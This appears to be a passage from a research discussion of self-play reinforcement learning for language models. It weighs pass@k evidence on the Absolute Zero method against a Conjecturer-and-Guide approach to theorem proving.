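The evidence on Absolute Zero points more towards faster learning. Chae and colleagues used pass@k to compare its 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models with their starting models. The trained models did better with few attempts. With many attempts, the starting models scored higher, but not by a statistically significant margin. On these tests, training on self-made tasks made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but did not measurably widen the range of problems they could solve.

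Chae and colleagues also argue that this limit is built into the method, partly because a single update can multiply the combined probability of very improbable solutions only by a limited factor. But these factors compound. If each update could multiply the probability by 1.01, then 1,000 updates could multiply it by about 20,000. The argument therefore doesn't rule out large changes over a long training run, especially if easier problems strengthen steps that a harder proof also needs.

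Absolute Zero's tasks only have to be valid and moderately difficult, whereas the Conjecturer writes each problem to help with a particular unsolved theorem. When *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* removed both the targets and the Guide, the Conjecturer still produced many difficult problems, but the Solver proved no more targets than with ordinary RL.
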